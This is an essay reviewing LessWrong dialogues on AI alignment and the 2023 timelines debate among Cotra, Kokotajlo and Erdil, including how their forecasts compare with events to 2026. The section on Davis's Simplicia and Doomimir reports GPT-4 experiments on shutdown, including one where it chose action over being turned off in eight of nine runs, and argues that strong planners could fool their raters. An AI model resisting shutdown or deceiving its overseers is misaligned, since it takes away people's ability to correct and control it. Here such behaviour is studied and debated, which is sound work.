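Fernandez said he had once put the chance of alignment by default at around 2^-10,000, and Soares offered 2^-100. One reader was appalled and thought that anyone who had been wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude should stop making such estimates. Soares replied that these weren't betting odds. If it takes 10,000 yes-or-no choices to describe human values, a program picked at random has a 2^-10,000 chance of getting them all right. He thought the training data would settle many of those choices, but he could still see at least 33 settings with ten options each, which gives 10^33 combinations, or about 2^110. He added that the chance of his being wrong about which models training favors was greater than 2^-100, and that any deliberate attempt at alignment would change the odds completely.

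Both men had understood this without saying it, because they were writing for each other. Another reader defended the chat on those grounds, and valued it for hunches that rarely appear in essays.

A better objection to the counting argument itself was that it would also have predicted that GPT-3 couldn't work, since there are more useless ways than useful ones for a language model to score well in training. A commenter suggested testing the idea by training many different models and checking whether they behave alike in new situations. If they do, training is much more selective than the count implies. Others asked why Soares hadn't simply talked to Pope and Belrose. One user replied that they had found the pair's writing hard to engage with directly and had learned more by discussing it with friends.

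The participants in *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether "good" is a natural abstraction, started by agreeing on a plan for finding a crux, which Fernandez and Soares didn't have. They would state their positions, then question each other to find facts that each expected the other to have missed, and then debate and look for concrete cruxes. They published the text unedited, typos included. Asking about blind spots before debating might have helped Fernandez and Soares, who took a long time to discover how much they agreed on.

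### Six people on a way of doing research

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is about Soares's proposal that alignment researchers clear up basic confusions about how minds pursue goals before trying to build anything. The dialogue began with an interview in which Kwa described trying this during his year at MIRI, and three of his teammates joined later.

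Kwa had joined a small team that Soares advised for about four hours a day, one week in six. The team set out to study the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment doesn't. Its method was to find pairs of conflicting intuitions, such as that something must be possible and that it can't be, and work through examples until the conflict disappeared. Kwa said he never learned how to find useful pairs. The team usually dropped a problem within days or months, and he was disappointed with what it produced.

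Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and poor communication. He said Soares became visibly distressed when he thought the team had misunderstood something, so its members voiced fewer disagreements. They also needed Soares's permission to share his ideas outside the project, because he feared the ideas might help companies build more powerful AI. The team was meant to learn his way of thinking, so it was hard to tell which ideas were his, and the members shared very little.

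Jeremy Gillen, who had joined in May 2023, disagreed with much of this. He too thought the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but said he had learned more in six months than at any other time. He found Kwa's complaint about the lack of concrete problems odd, because turning vague problems into concrete ones was the skill they were there to learn. Kwa replied that people learn a skill best on problems they can solve at least half the time, and the team wasn't close to that.

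When Raemon asked for an example, Gillen described trying to design an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. His first version kept its knowledge in a network of linked variables, so that it could replace part of its picture of the world with a more detailed one and leave the goal alone. Peter Barnett, another teammate, noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing that required the agent to predict its own future planning, which raised problems that MIRI had worked on years before. Gillen came away understanding why that earlier work existed, but had found nothing new. The example supports both men's views, since Gillen had learned a good deal but the team had no result to publish.

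Barnett described his view as between theirs. He thought the team had lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising, but he also thought he now understood why many alignment proposals fail. Vivek Hebbar was still excited about a direction he had started in June, and credited Soares's mentoring for it.

Soares wasn't part of the original conversation, but the others contacted him afterwards and Kwa added his reply at the end. After skimming some of the text, Soares said it mainly lacked context. He remembered that Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and that he had agreed only reluctantly to give it occasional attention. He had also told Kwa that if he saw a way to solve alignment by experimenting on a small language model, he would be doing it himself. This context makes some of the faults Kwa described look like the expected result of a limited arrangement, but it doesn't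 address Kwa's point about people keeping their disagreements to themselves.

Soares's writing on the sharp left turn had once seemed vague and confusing to Kwa. By the end of the project it seemed natural, though he still gave it less than an 80% chance of being basically true. Kwa wanted to move to work with faster feedback, and argued that data usually matters more than theory. As examples, he said that biologists discovered the structure of DNA from X-ray images, and that physicists could easily have found relativity if they had been able to watch the clocks on GPS satellites drift.

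A long comment under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* defended early conceptual work and disputed many of Kwa's specific claims. Kwa later added notes to his own replies. In one, he says that a comment by the user aysja changed his mind about relativity, and in another he refers readers to the same comment for important context on DNA. He left his original arguments in place, so readers can see what he first thought and which parts he later gave up.

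## The 2023 dialogue on AI timelines, which put numbers on the disagreement

Karnofsky and Soares had each considered what observation would change their minds, but they found no test that satisfied them both. In November 2023 Habryka tried something similar with AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. He invited three people to a three-hour written dialogue: Ajeya Cotra, from the 2021 MIRI conversations; Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; and Ege Erdil, of the research organisation Epoch. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject.

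*AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, begins with two questions. In what year could AI systems replace 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely? And in what year will humanity or its descendants use 1,000 times as much energy as today? The jobs question is about what AI could do, so it doesn't require employers to have replaced anyone. Kokotajlo's median for that question was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, meaning that each thought AI was as likely as not to be capable of this by then.

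They soon dropped the energy question. Erdil said he was generally sceptical of arguments with wild conclusions, and that this affected his view of energy most. Kokotajlo thought such scepticism was a worse guide than explicit models and debate, and suggested they talk about jobs instead.

In the comments, a reader later put the chance of a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%. By the reader's figures, world energy use has never doubled in much less than 20 years, and a thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, or some 200 years at that pace. The reply was that past growth rates come from human industry, and that a million superintelligent systems directing a country might design an economy that grows much faster. The energy question therefore depends largely on what kind of AI arrives and when, so the participants lost little by dropping it.

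### Why Erdil's median was so late

Cotra and Kokotajlo used much the same model to estimate how much computing power, or compute, developers would need to train a transformative AI, and when they would have that much. In the model, better algorithms reduce the amount needed. A later version by the researcher Tom Davidson adds the effect of AI systems that speed up AI research before they can do all of it.

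Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would look back on Davidson's model and think it had captured most of what mattered. If the model was right, he expected to agree with Cotra about jobs. If it was wrong, he expected the long timescales typical of technologies that nobody has a concrete plan to build, because he saw no other clear path to AGI.

Someone can half agree with Cotra and still have a median three times as long. Suppose Erdil's forecast were an even mix of Cotra's and a much slower one. At 13 years, Cotra's median, her half would contribute only 25%. The mix would reach 50% only when Cotra's forecast neared 100% or the slower one began to contribute.

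Cotra thought 50% was too low. She argued that almost every past forecast that came close to predicting when AI would get interesting had been based on compute, and said the roboticist Hans Moravec now looked very good. Erdil, who knew Moravec's forecast only second-hand, understood that in 1988 Moravec had expected AI comparable to the human brain by about 2010. If it arrived in 2037, near Cotra's median, it would have taken 49 years instead of 22, and Erdil didn't consider that a great success.

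He also described his own mistake of accepting an estimate of the compute needed to simulate evolution as a solid upper limit on what AI could need. He later noticed that the estimate ignored a selection effect. Only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to make such estimates, so our history may make the process look easier than it is. When he worked through the details, the correction turned out not to matter, but he hadn't known that when he accepted the argument. This is a fair reason for humility, though it doesn't show how much later a forecast should be.

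### Compute that money can still buy

Habryka suggested that Cotra and Kokotajlo might disagree mainly about what could happen before the "compute overhang" ran out. Until then, AI companies could scale up quickly by spending more on existing chips. Within a few years, a single training run would cost tens of billions of dollars, and progress would slow because further growth would require new data centres, chip factories and factory equipment.

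Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI able to replace 99% of remote workers would arrive before then, while Kokotajlo thought it was more likely than not. Habryka pointed out that this could make their graphs look further apart than their beliefs were. If one person thinks AGI needs slightly more compute than the other, much of their probability moves past the point where cheap growth ends, and their median moves by many years. Kokotajlo agreed that they disagreed about whether the overhang was enough, but said this followed from disagreements they were already discussing, which the overhang amplified but did not cause.

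One of those differences was over how much AIs that could do engineering work would speed up AI research. Habryka asked why they would help much if most progress came from buying compute. Kokotajlo, who was doing safety work on one of OpenAI's capabilities teams, thought about half of progress came from better algorithms. He guessed his team could work about ten times as fast with an AI that acted as a very fast remote engineer. He also saw many promising ways to improve current algorithms but was hesitant to describe them, so the other participants and readers could not judge that part of his case.

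Cotra thought "10x is a lot" and expected a system that looked like a good engineer to bring a smaller gain at first, until companies had reorganised their work around it. She had repeatedly overestimated how quickly impressive lab results would become useful products, and said that 2023 had brought the sort of products she had pictured for 2021. Kokotajlo admitted the same mistake but attributed the delay to fitting AI into products for the public. He thought AI companies could use the same systems in their own research much sooner.

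By this stage, Kokotajlo felt that he and Cotra agreed about the kinds of obstacle but disagreed about their size. Cotra said it is hard to argue about 25% versus 50%, because the gap is one bit of evidence and anyone can find one bit somewhere. The gap is closer to 1.6 bits, since going from 25% (odds of 1:3) to 50% (1:1) triples the odds, but her point still holds.

### Do delays add or multiply?

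Cotra also thought Kokotajlo's forecast left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil thought the same of Cotra's. Kokotajlo suggested, as a possible crux, that the other two treated delay as a multiplier on the whole forecast, whereas he would add about three years.

He reasoned that people underestimate how long things take when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of the decades-long improvement in computer chips to allow for delays. He thought the shortest AI timelines came from imagining steps and the longer ones from extending trends, so he applied the multiplier only to the short ones. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, two years away, and had doubled the two years to get 2027. He was open to adding a few more years but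 found it very implausible that he should add 15.

Kokotajlo's distinction is useful, but applying it takes judgement. The trend in compute was well measured, but the claim that a certain amount of compute would be enough for AGI was not a trend.

### Learning unfamiliar skills

The most promising crux was how well AI systems could learn skills far from anything in their training. Like Yudkowsky in 2021, Cotra compared AI with human brains, which evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies. She thought language models were nowhere near as able to apply what they knew to new tasks. GPT-4 could learn the rules of a new party game from an explanation, but she considered it far worse at this than at coding. Erdil was struck by reports that GPT-4 could barely play noughts and crosses. Readers who tried it found that it could follow the rules but often missed winning moves, and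 one could not get it to play well after trying for an hour.

Cotra asked Erdil whether he would change his mind if an AI passed a certain test in 2025. Developers would train the AI to learn one new video game after another, across several genres, and then give it a first-person shooter for the first time. To pass, it would have to become decent at the shooter after about an hour of play. Erdil said he would probably move substantially towards her view if that happened.

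Habryka assumed that Cotra expected this kind of transfer within a few years, and was surprised that she leaned towards thinking it wouldn't happen. She expected developers to do without it by training AI directly on the work they wanted done. She compared such systems to grizzly bears, which are born with instincts for catching salmon. An AI might have equally deep instincts for coding and still be slow to learn anything else. She expected this approach to leave awkward gaps, which was why she found Erdil's slower future plausible.

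Transfer was not a double crux in Sabien's sense, because Cotra and Erdil made roughly the same prediction about it. They disagreed about whether AI could take over AI research without it. Habryka wrote in his introduction that a large improvement in transfer would shift all three towards shorter timelines. According to the more careful summary that all three approved at the end of the session, Erdil would move towards Cotra and Cotra towards Kokotajlo, but Kokotajlo did not regard extreme transfer as a crux for him.

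Habryka mostly tried to stop the participants from guessing at each other's views. He asked them to open by stating which of their beliefs the others would most dispute, explained technical terms for readers, and kept the conversation on Cotra and Kokotajlo before bringing in Erdil. He also asked whether the forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing down. Kokotajlo had assumed a delay of at most a year, while Cotra included regulation among many ordinary sources of delay, so they left the topic.

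### Six imagined stages

Before the final exercise, Erdil described his median world. Training runs would grow until they hit supply limits in perhaps 5 to 10 years. An AI might win gold at the mathematical olympiad in five years, and a single AI lab might earn about $30 billion a year in ten. The industry would look like today's technology companies, which are valuable but have not transformed the economy. Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering would take 30 more years rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that his median only expressed the odds at which he would bet. He gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years.

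Kokotajlo then described a much faster future in six stages. For each stage, he asked how likely each participant would think AGI by 2027 was if they had seen events reach that point. He included stage 0, the situation on the day of the dialogue.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. November 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a model larger than GPT-4 reads screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
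| 2. Third quarter of 2024: it becomes a general assistant that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a larger model plays board games and some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Third quarter of 2025: the model keeps learning from customers, and millions treat it as a co-worker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: the next version does basically all of its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
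| 6. Third quarter of 2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Changes of mind look smaller than they are when percentages are near 0 or 100, so it helps to convert the percentages to odds. The odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p). Between stages 4 and 5, Erdil's odds rose about 44-fold, from 0.30/0.70 (about 0.43) to 0.95/0.05 (19). Cotra's rose 2.2-fold, from 3 to about 6.7, and Kokotajlo's rose 2.1-fold, from 9 to 19.

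By Bayes' rule, this factor is how many times more likely the person thinks the new event is if AGI comes by 2027 than if it doesn't. Kokotajlo and Cotra treated reaching stage 5 from stage 4 as mild evidence, while Erdil treated it as almost conclusive. Erdil's exact factor depends on rounding, since an answer of 94% would have made it 37, but no reasonable rounding would bring it near the others.

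Between stage 0 and stage 4, Kokotajlo's odds rose 9-fold, Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's about 7-fold. Erdil still considered AGI by 2027 unlikely at stage 4 because his starting odds were so low, not because he thought the first four stages were much weaker evidence. Nobody seems to have noticed this during the session, which was almost over.

### What stage 5 meant

Another participant, probably Cotra, was surprised by Erdil's 95%. One might have expected someone with timelines of several decades to think that even fast AI research would take another ten years or so to produce AGI. Erdil replied that he had relied on the sentence saying the AI was basically doing all the work by itself. He could hardly imagine an AI running a whole AI lab without being AGI.

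The questioner had instead taken the stage to mean that the AI did the research and engineering while people managed it, without necessarily being able to do every other job. Erdil said that in this case he would be below 95%. If the AI could automate research but not the rest of the lab's work, which he didn't expect, he might raise his stage 4 estimate only slightly or not at all. His factor would then fall from 44 to near 1.

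The largest number in the exercise came mostly from one ambiguous sentence. It was still useful because it led to a question that exposed a real difference. Erdil expected the ability to automate AI research to arrive at the same time as general ability, and Cotra did not. This was the same disagreement as the earlier one about grizzly bears.

Much of the ambiguity was avoidable. The dialogue had opened with a fairly precise question about remote jobs, but the exercise asked about "AGI" and left each person to define it. Cotra had just said that she disliked the term, and Erdil had said that it would become increasingly meaningless in his median world. Stage 3 was also ambiguous because it did not specify how the AI had learned to play games, which Cotra noted should matter to Erdil. He had assumed that it had trained on similar games, so he raised his estimate only from 12% to 15%. The scenario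 came close to the one test they had agreed on but did not include it.

Kokotajlo had written the stages hastily and welcomed suggestions for making them more precise. Erdil warned that they were too vague for anyone to say later whether they had happened. Habryka wanted everyone to write a sequence of events and the others to say how each event would change their forecasts. This would show which events a sceptic considers important, whereas Kokotajlo's version showed only how the others responded to his events.

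### How the forecasts moved

The dialogue came up for LessWrong's review of 2023 posts around the start of 2025, and all three forecasters described in the comments how their views had changed.

Cotra's timelines had become much shorter. Around the time of the dialogue, she had launched a programme to fund tests of AI agents on practical tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI systems to be about halfway to the maximum scores by the end of 2024 and to approach the maximum during 2026. They were on course to approach it by early 2025, about twice as fast as she had expected. She gave no new date but said her view was now similar to that of a reviewer who placed himself at the geometric mean of her view and Kokotajlo's. The geometric mean of their medians in the dialogue, 13 and 4 years, is about 7 years.

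One commenter questioned part of Cotra's evidence. On CyBench, a set of computer security challenges, all the models in a recent study had failed almost every task that took people more than 40 minutes. Someone replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, and that most experts would need longer. This matters because Cotra's claim was about tasks that take human experts several hours.

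Some of her own evidence supported longer timelines. She had expected an AI assistant that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it, but she still got almost no use from AI agents. She said that if she had seen such an assistant as well as the faster progress on tests, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. He gave its absence little weight because in 2021 he had predicted that useful assistants would come only a year or two before superintelligence.

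Erdil shortened his forecast for the complete automation of remote work from 40 years to 30. He was particularly impressed by how fast AI companies' revenue had grown. But he thought progress on acting independently and staying coherent over long tasks was still roughly on trend, so he didn't cut his forecast by half or more. Kokotajlo kept 2027 as his median year for AGI. Agents had improved faster than he expected in 2024, while large new models had come more slowly.

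All three explained their positions by pointing to what AI systems had done since 2023, and none credited an argument from the dialogue. But the dialogue did affect how they described the change. Cotra could say which expectation had failed and by how much, partly because she had already explained to the others why her forecast wasn't earlier.

### The forecasts and events up to late 2026

Erdil seems to have underestimated progress on the two clearest milestones in his median scenario. He expected AI to win olympiad gold in about 2028, and it did so in July 2025. He expected a lab to be earning $30 billion a year in about 2033, but OpenAI had already passed that rate by August 2026, according to the Business Times article *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. A run rate extrapolates recent income to a full year, so it can overstate what a company goes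 on to earn, but the miss is large either way. The early gold medal doesn't refute his broader claim that such achievements would leave the economy largely unchanged.

Kokotajlo's scenario was too fast, since the third quarter of 2026 ended without the superintelligence in stage 6. He has since stressed that it was a thought experiment to find out how people would change their minds, and that his median at the time was AGI in 2027, with superintelligence within a year. The scenario should therefore not count as a failed forecast.

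When Kokotajlo returned to the scenario in the comments, he thought the world was roughly at stage 4, a few months behind schedule. One missing element was continual learning, since companies were updating their models about once a month instead of letting them learn as they worked. Another commenter doubted that training on customers' data explained much of the recent progress, and asked whether people who weren't programmers really treated AI as a co-worker. The commenter didn't really do so, but said others might. Kokotajlo agreed that one could argue for stage 3 and suggested a point between stages 3 and 4.

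That commenter also asked whether anyone would keep to the numbers from 2023. If stage 4 had arrived, the three should have put the chance of AGI within about two and a half years at 90%, 75% and 30%, unless other evidence had changed their minds. The commenter suspected that all three estimates were now lower, and Erdil confirmed that his was. He had warned that the stages were vague, and he could no longer remember how he had interpreted stage 4. But he didn't think superintelligent AGI had a 30% chance of arriving in the next few years, so he must have meant something more impressive. He judged the actual world to be around the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in 2023, and said his predictions about the pace of progress had been consistently too cautious.

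The same discussion produced a way to score the scenario. Multiplying each of its delays by 1.7, counting from November 2023, makes the stages fit events well. Useful agents arrived in the second quarter of 2025 instead of the scenario's third quarter of 2024, and stage 3 came at the end of 2025. With this adjustment, stage 4 would arrive in late 2026. Continuing the same arithmetic puts stage 5 in the second half of 2027 and stage 6 in the second half of 2028.

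This seems to support the view that delays multiply, but adding nine months fits stages 2 and 3 equally well, since both were about nine months late. That rule would have put stage 4 in the second quarter of 2026. Two stages with disputed dates aren't enough to show which rule is better.

The forecasters' latest views are hard to compare because they have since answered different questions. Cotra gave no new median in the comments, and Erdil gave one for remote work in 2025 but discussed only superintelligence when he returned. Kokotajlo gave 2027 in the review but has since published an update. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, April 2026) is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

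### Other uses of the exercise

Kokotajlo and others repeated the scenario exercise several times. Participants told him it was valuable, but that the discussion helped less than having to write out their own median scenario, so later sessions were mostly just writing. This is odd for a method meant to bring out disagreements between people. Writing probably helped more because someone can give a single median year without noticing a gap in their reasoning, whereas to write a story they have to decide what happens in each year. The reviewer who placed himself between Cotra and Kokotajlo thought the prototype might be the dialogue's most important effect, though he wasn't sure how many participants had changed their minds.

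Kokotajlo also discussed the stages with a reader who doubted that AI could take over 99% of remote jobs within four years. The reader argued that language models lacked long-term memory and the ability to explore, get stuck and try again, so they couldn't do a software project that takes a skilled person a week. Kokotajlo agreed that AGI would need both but expected significant progress within one to three years. He guessed that stage 2 would do the most to change this reader's mind, since it would show that developers could train continuously running agents.

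Another reader called most of the dialogue "wasted effort" because it relied too much on an outside view, meaning general patterns from other technologies. The reader argued that the human brain sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the compute AGI would need, and that forecasters should work from a detailed picture of how the first AGI would function. The reader trusted Kokotajlo most for that reason. Despite these objections, the reader thought careful forecasts of this kind were worth making. The criticism is reasonable for Erdil, whose case depended on unknown obstacles, but less fair to Kokotajlo and Cotra. Kokotajlo opened by saying he now put much less weight on the comparison with the brain, and Cotra agreed. They spent much of their time on what AI built from language models could and couldn't do.

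Kokotajlo and Erdil later found a more precise question over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. The question was when AI assistants would be able to build and run most of them if he designed the experiments and interpreted the results himself. By Kokotajlo's account, he thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within 15. Unlike stage 5, this question specifies which work the AI does and which work a person still does.

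## Dialogues in which one author writes both sides

In a simulated dialogue, one author writes every speaker and so doesn't need a partner. For the 2023 dialogue on AI timelines, by contrast, Habryka had to bring three busy forecasters together for three hours. According to an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, people who have taken a side tend to overrate the arguments for it, and a dialogue partly corrects this because one of the speakers has to argue for the other side.

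Some evidence suggests that writing both sides helps the writer. In one psychology experiment, half the participants wrote a dialogue between supporters of rival candidates in a city election, and the other half wrote an essay on the candidates' merits. Everyone then wrote a television advertisement for the candidate they preferred. Those who had written dialogues mentioned more of the city's problems and criticised more of the proposed solutions. But the experiment compared dialogues with essays, so it doesn't show whether an invented opponent is as useful as a real one.

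### Simplicia and Doomimir

Zack M. Davis wrote *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* in October 2023 as a one-act play. One character, Simplicia Optimistovna, is fairly hopeful about alignment, and the other, Doomimir Doomovitch, thinks all is lost. They argue about whether it is good news that large language models (LLMs) do what people ask.

Doomimir begins by claiming that nobody knows how to make an AI corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it. Simplicia shows him a chat in which GPT-4 agrees to be shut down so that its user can adjust its goals. He calls this roleplay and says the same model would claim to be a cat or a rock if given different instructions. He has always expected an advanced AI to understand what people want but not care.

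Simplicia agrees that the model is playing a role, but thinks the model does useful work by playing that role. She mentions SayCan, which uses a language model to turn "I spilled something; can you help?" into steps for a robot, such as finding a sponge. The model learned those steps from the way people solve problems. When a model stops imitating people, for instance by repeating one phrase over and over, it also stops being useful.

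She has also checked whether GPT-4 accepts shutdown only because it can't follow the argument for resisting. When she told it to play an AI that maximises paperclips, it seemed to follow that argument well. Doomimir suspects that GPT-4 had read about such AIs, but she got much the same result when she replaced "paperclips" with a nonsense word. When GPT-4 played an obsessive pizza chef, it minded having the oven off for a week. But the model did obey when she commanded it to.

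Doomimir asks Simplicia to imagine a captured alien forced to act in a play. The script may say that the alien's character is obedient, but the director can't tell from this whether the alien will rebel after the show. Simplicia answers that the alien already had goals before learning her lines. She says that training a neural network is more like fitting a curve to data, and she is struck by how sensibly the curve behaves between the data points.

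Her example is a small network that learns addition modulo 59, in which totals wrap around to zero at 59, like hours on a clock. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums. If researchers train the network on 80% of them, about 696 remain, and each could have any of 59 answers. About 59^696 functions therefore fit the training data perfectly, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The network still learns to add, though someone reasoning from the count alone would have called this hopeless. Readers had raised the same objection to Soares's counting argument, using GPT-3 as their example.

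Doomimir then brings up evolution and contraception, as Yudkowsky had with Ngo. Simplicia replies that people still eat, make friends and tell stories, as their distant ancestors did, and that AI developers can choose the training data as well as the training method. Doomimir says that this looks like success to her only because she shares those tastes, and that an AI might satisfy its own drives in a way that people would find horrible. Simplicia agrees that this could happen, and claims only that current methods aren't obviously doomed.

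Much of the rest concerns more powerful systems. Doomimir expects a strong enough planner to find ways to fool whoever rates its plans, whether a person or another language model. Simplicia asks whether anyone needs such a planner, since many cheap, clever language models that stay in character might be enough to stop others from building something worse. Doomimir thinks this would already give the AI control of the future.

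The best candidate for a crux comes earlier, when Simplicia asks at what point obedience breaks down, and in what kinds of system. Doomimir refuses to answer. He thinks nobody should run a search that would look for ways to kill them if it had unlimited computing power. Davis leaves the question open. At the end, Doomimir concludes "We're hosed" after the two characters agree that the outcome depends on the AI community working out which of them is right.

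### Davis's bet

Davis later reviewed his own piece and quoted what he had told his draft readers. He wrote that MIRI still expected disaster for the same basic reasons as in 2016, while many people saw that GPT-4 was good at doing what they meant and wondered whether alignment was easy. In his "uncharitable paraphrase", MIRI had replied that these people were idiots who had missed the core arguments. Davis agreed that they had missed something but thought they deserved a better answer.

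Davis was betting that he could write a better debate alone than "the arguments being had by separate people in the wild". He thought Simplicia understood things that Matthew Barnett, who was arguing a hopeful case on LessWrong, did not. Davis also had his own doubts about the pessimistic view. He found it liberating to give them to a character with a foolish name, because he could explore them in public without staking his reputation on their being right.

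It is reasonable for one author to write both sides because real opponents often miss their own best arguments. When Scott Alexander questioned Yudkowsky about how an AI gets its goals, he didn't pursue a good question, and readers had to make the strongest objection for him. An author with no partner waiting can spend days looking for the best reply on each side.

The obvious objection to writing both sides is that the author decides which side gets the good replies. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Philosophical Dialogues* (2008), points out that one character does almost all the talking in the last two parts of David Hume's dialogues on religion. Schwitzgebel thinks a dialogue can present more than one side well, but that this normally takes authors who actually disagree. He concluded that "There's nothing like genuinely engaging with an opponent," having recently written a book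 that way with Russ Hurlburt.

An author working alone also can't be corrected by the other speaker. Davis at first gave the number of functions in the addition example as about 41,000, which is 59 times 696, instead of 59 to the power of 696. The mistake made Simplicia's argument look far weaker than it was. A reader spotted it in the comments, and Davis fixed it.

### Would the other side accept its lines?

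An author can test a simulated dialogue by asking people who hold each view whether they would accept the lines written for them. Davis applied a version of this test only to Doomimir. He told his early readers that if Doomimir failed to match MIRI's position, it would be a serious flaw he needed to fix. He didn't intend Simplicia, the other character, to speak for anyone in particular.

One reader thought Davis had failed because, in the original version, Doomimir said that "capabilities generalize further than alignment" while discussing models that repeat themselves. The reader offered to bet that Yudkowsky or Soares would say they wouldn't bring up that idea in that context. Davis deleted the phrase but kept the rest of the line, which he thought made a legitimate point. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares gave a verdict in the discussion, so the objection rests on the reader's prediction of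 what they would say.

Doomimir's line about the alien actress did better in one respect, because it was close to something a real pessimist had said, even if other pessimists would have put it differently. One reader called the actress a bad model of language models, because it implies that they are nice only out of a hidden motive. Someone replied that very few pessimists believe current models have such motives. The next reply quoted Yudkowsky, who had answered a question about language models by asking people to imagine a captured alien civilisation that was bombed whenever its output was wrong.

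Some readers on Simplicia's side objected to what she concedes. She accepts that a superintelligence would eventually have a utility function (a consistent ranking of outcomes) and that obedience should break down at some point before then. One reader thought she "concedes too much", because this applies at most to a superintelligent agent. This reader argued that GPT models had become much more intelligent between GPT-2 and GPT-4 without becoming more like agents, since the extra intelligence went into predicting text. Another reader denied that having a utility function would make obedience break down.

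Some of the best objections came from commenters. One replied with a dialogue in which a character called Simon Strawman defends Simplicia's first example. The commenter pointed out that nobody in the example tries to shut GPT-4 down, because the user only types a sentence about doing so. In a better test, researchers would give a goal to an AI agent that can act on its plans, pause it, insert a note that the user is trying to shut it down, and see whether it plans to allow this. The commenter expected such an agent to pass but didn't think this mattered, because they expected such agents to be uncompetitive even with humans. Such agents were on sale by 2026, so the test matters more than the commenter expected.

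Another reader, who shared Simon's view, then objected that Simon's argument for it was too weak. The reader suggested that developers could give ChatGPT a function called "shutdown", describe it as permanently deleting the model, and see whether ChatGPT used it when told to. This reader had quickly found a better argument than the one written for Simon.

Another reader described an experiment run with several other people. GPT-4 usually agreed to be turned off when asked directly. But when the experimenters described an immediate threat to its user that only direct action could prevent, it chose to act in eight of nine runs, and the ninth was cut off. This was also only text about a scenario, but it is a better reply to Simplicia's chat than any Davis wrote for Doomimir.

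Other commenters questioned whether the debate should focus on language models, as both characters largely assume. One thought Simplicia was right about models that learn from human examples, but expected developers to find ways for AI to gain abilities without such examples. Developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, so her argument applies less clearly to the systems of 2026 than to GPT-4.

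The moderator who chose the debate for LessWrong's curated list thought it partly straw-manned both sides, but said it helped them understand the contrast between two views they often sympathised with. Another reader called the debate and its sequels the best work they knew of on refining the key cruxes. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* lists the debate at number 14.

In the first sequel, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia tells Doomimir that their last conversation was "kind of all over the place" and asks to discuss a couple of points in more detail. *The Standard Analogy* begins a minute later, when Simplicia asks for the empirical evidence behind his pessimism. One reader of *The Standard Analogy* thought Simplicia still hadn't grasped the argument she was trying to answer. Because Davis writes both characters, another sequel couldn't give Simplicia an understanding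 that he lacked himself.

### Yudkowsky and the invented OpenPhil

Yudkowsky gave himself a part in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue attacking forecasts based on comparing computers with brains. It opens in 1988 with an imaginary Hans Moravec, who forecasts AGI in 2010 because supercomputers should match the brain's computing power by then. A character called Eliezer replies that the date depends on how much computing power is available, which is all Moravec has graphed, and also on how much people know about building minds and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge.

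Another character, Humbali, argues for humility and keeps asking what happens if Eliezer is wrong. When Humbali suggests that AGI might require simulating every neurotransmitter in a brain, a "modern person" interrupts to call this an obvious straw argument. Moravec and Eliezer shout back that people really would argue this way. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection, but a reply from two of his own characters isn't evidence that anyone holds Humbali's view.

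The last opponent is called OpenPhil, after Open Philanthropy, where Ajeya Cotra had written a long report on the subject. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives the report's forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Because the character stood for a real organisation, someone from there could say whether its lines were fair.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky rejected many of the character's claims. The character assumes that developers will build AGI with deep learning, the method behind current systems. Karnofsky answered that the report doesn't depend on this assumption. Cotra had estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, and argued that by then somebody would plausibly have taken either that route or a cheaper one. A new method could therefore bring the date forward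 without making the estimate useless.

The character also calls Moravec's estimate an obvious mistake. Karnofsky thought the estimate was impressive for a forecast made decades ahead, and Cotra said much the same in the 2023 timelines dialogue. About half of Karnofsky's reply is quotations, because he had often been surprised by how badly people misdescribe the work they criticise.

Karnofsky did recognise one line, in which the character asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper limit on the computing power needed. That is close to his own case for the report. Eliezer answers that current methods may not work at all, and that a scaled-up GPT would probably stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky accepted this as a real disagreement but complained that most of the piece was about other things. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, but developers also changed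 how they train them, so this isn't a clean test of Yudkowsky's guess.

Yudkowsky could have learned most of this by showing Karnofsky or Cotra a draft. Karnofsky later showed Soares a draft when he summarised their disagreement. A person portrayed in a simulated dialogue could mark any line they wouldn't say and suggest a replacement.

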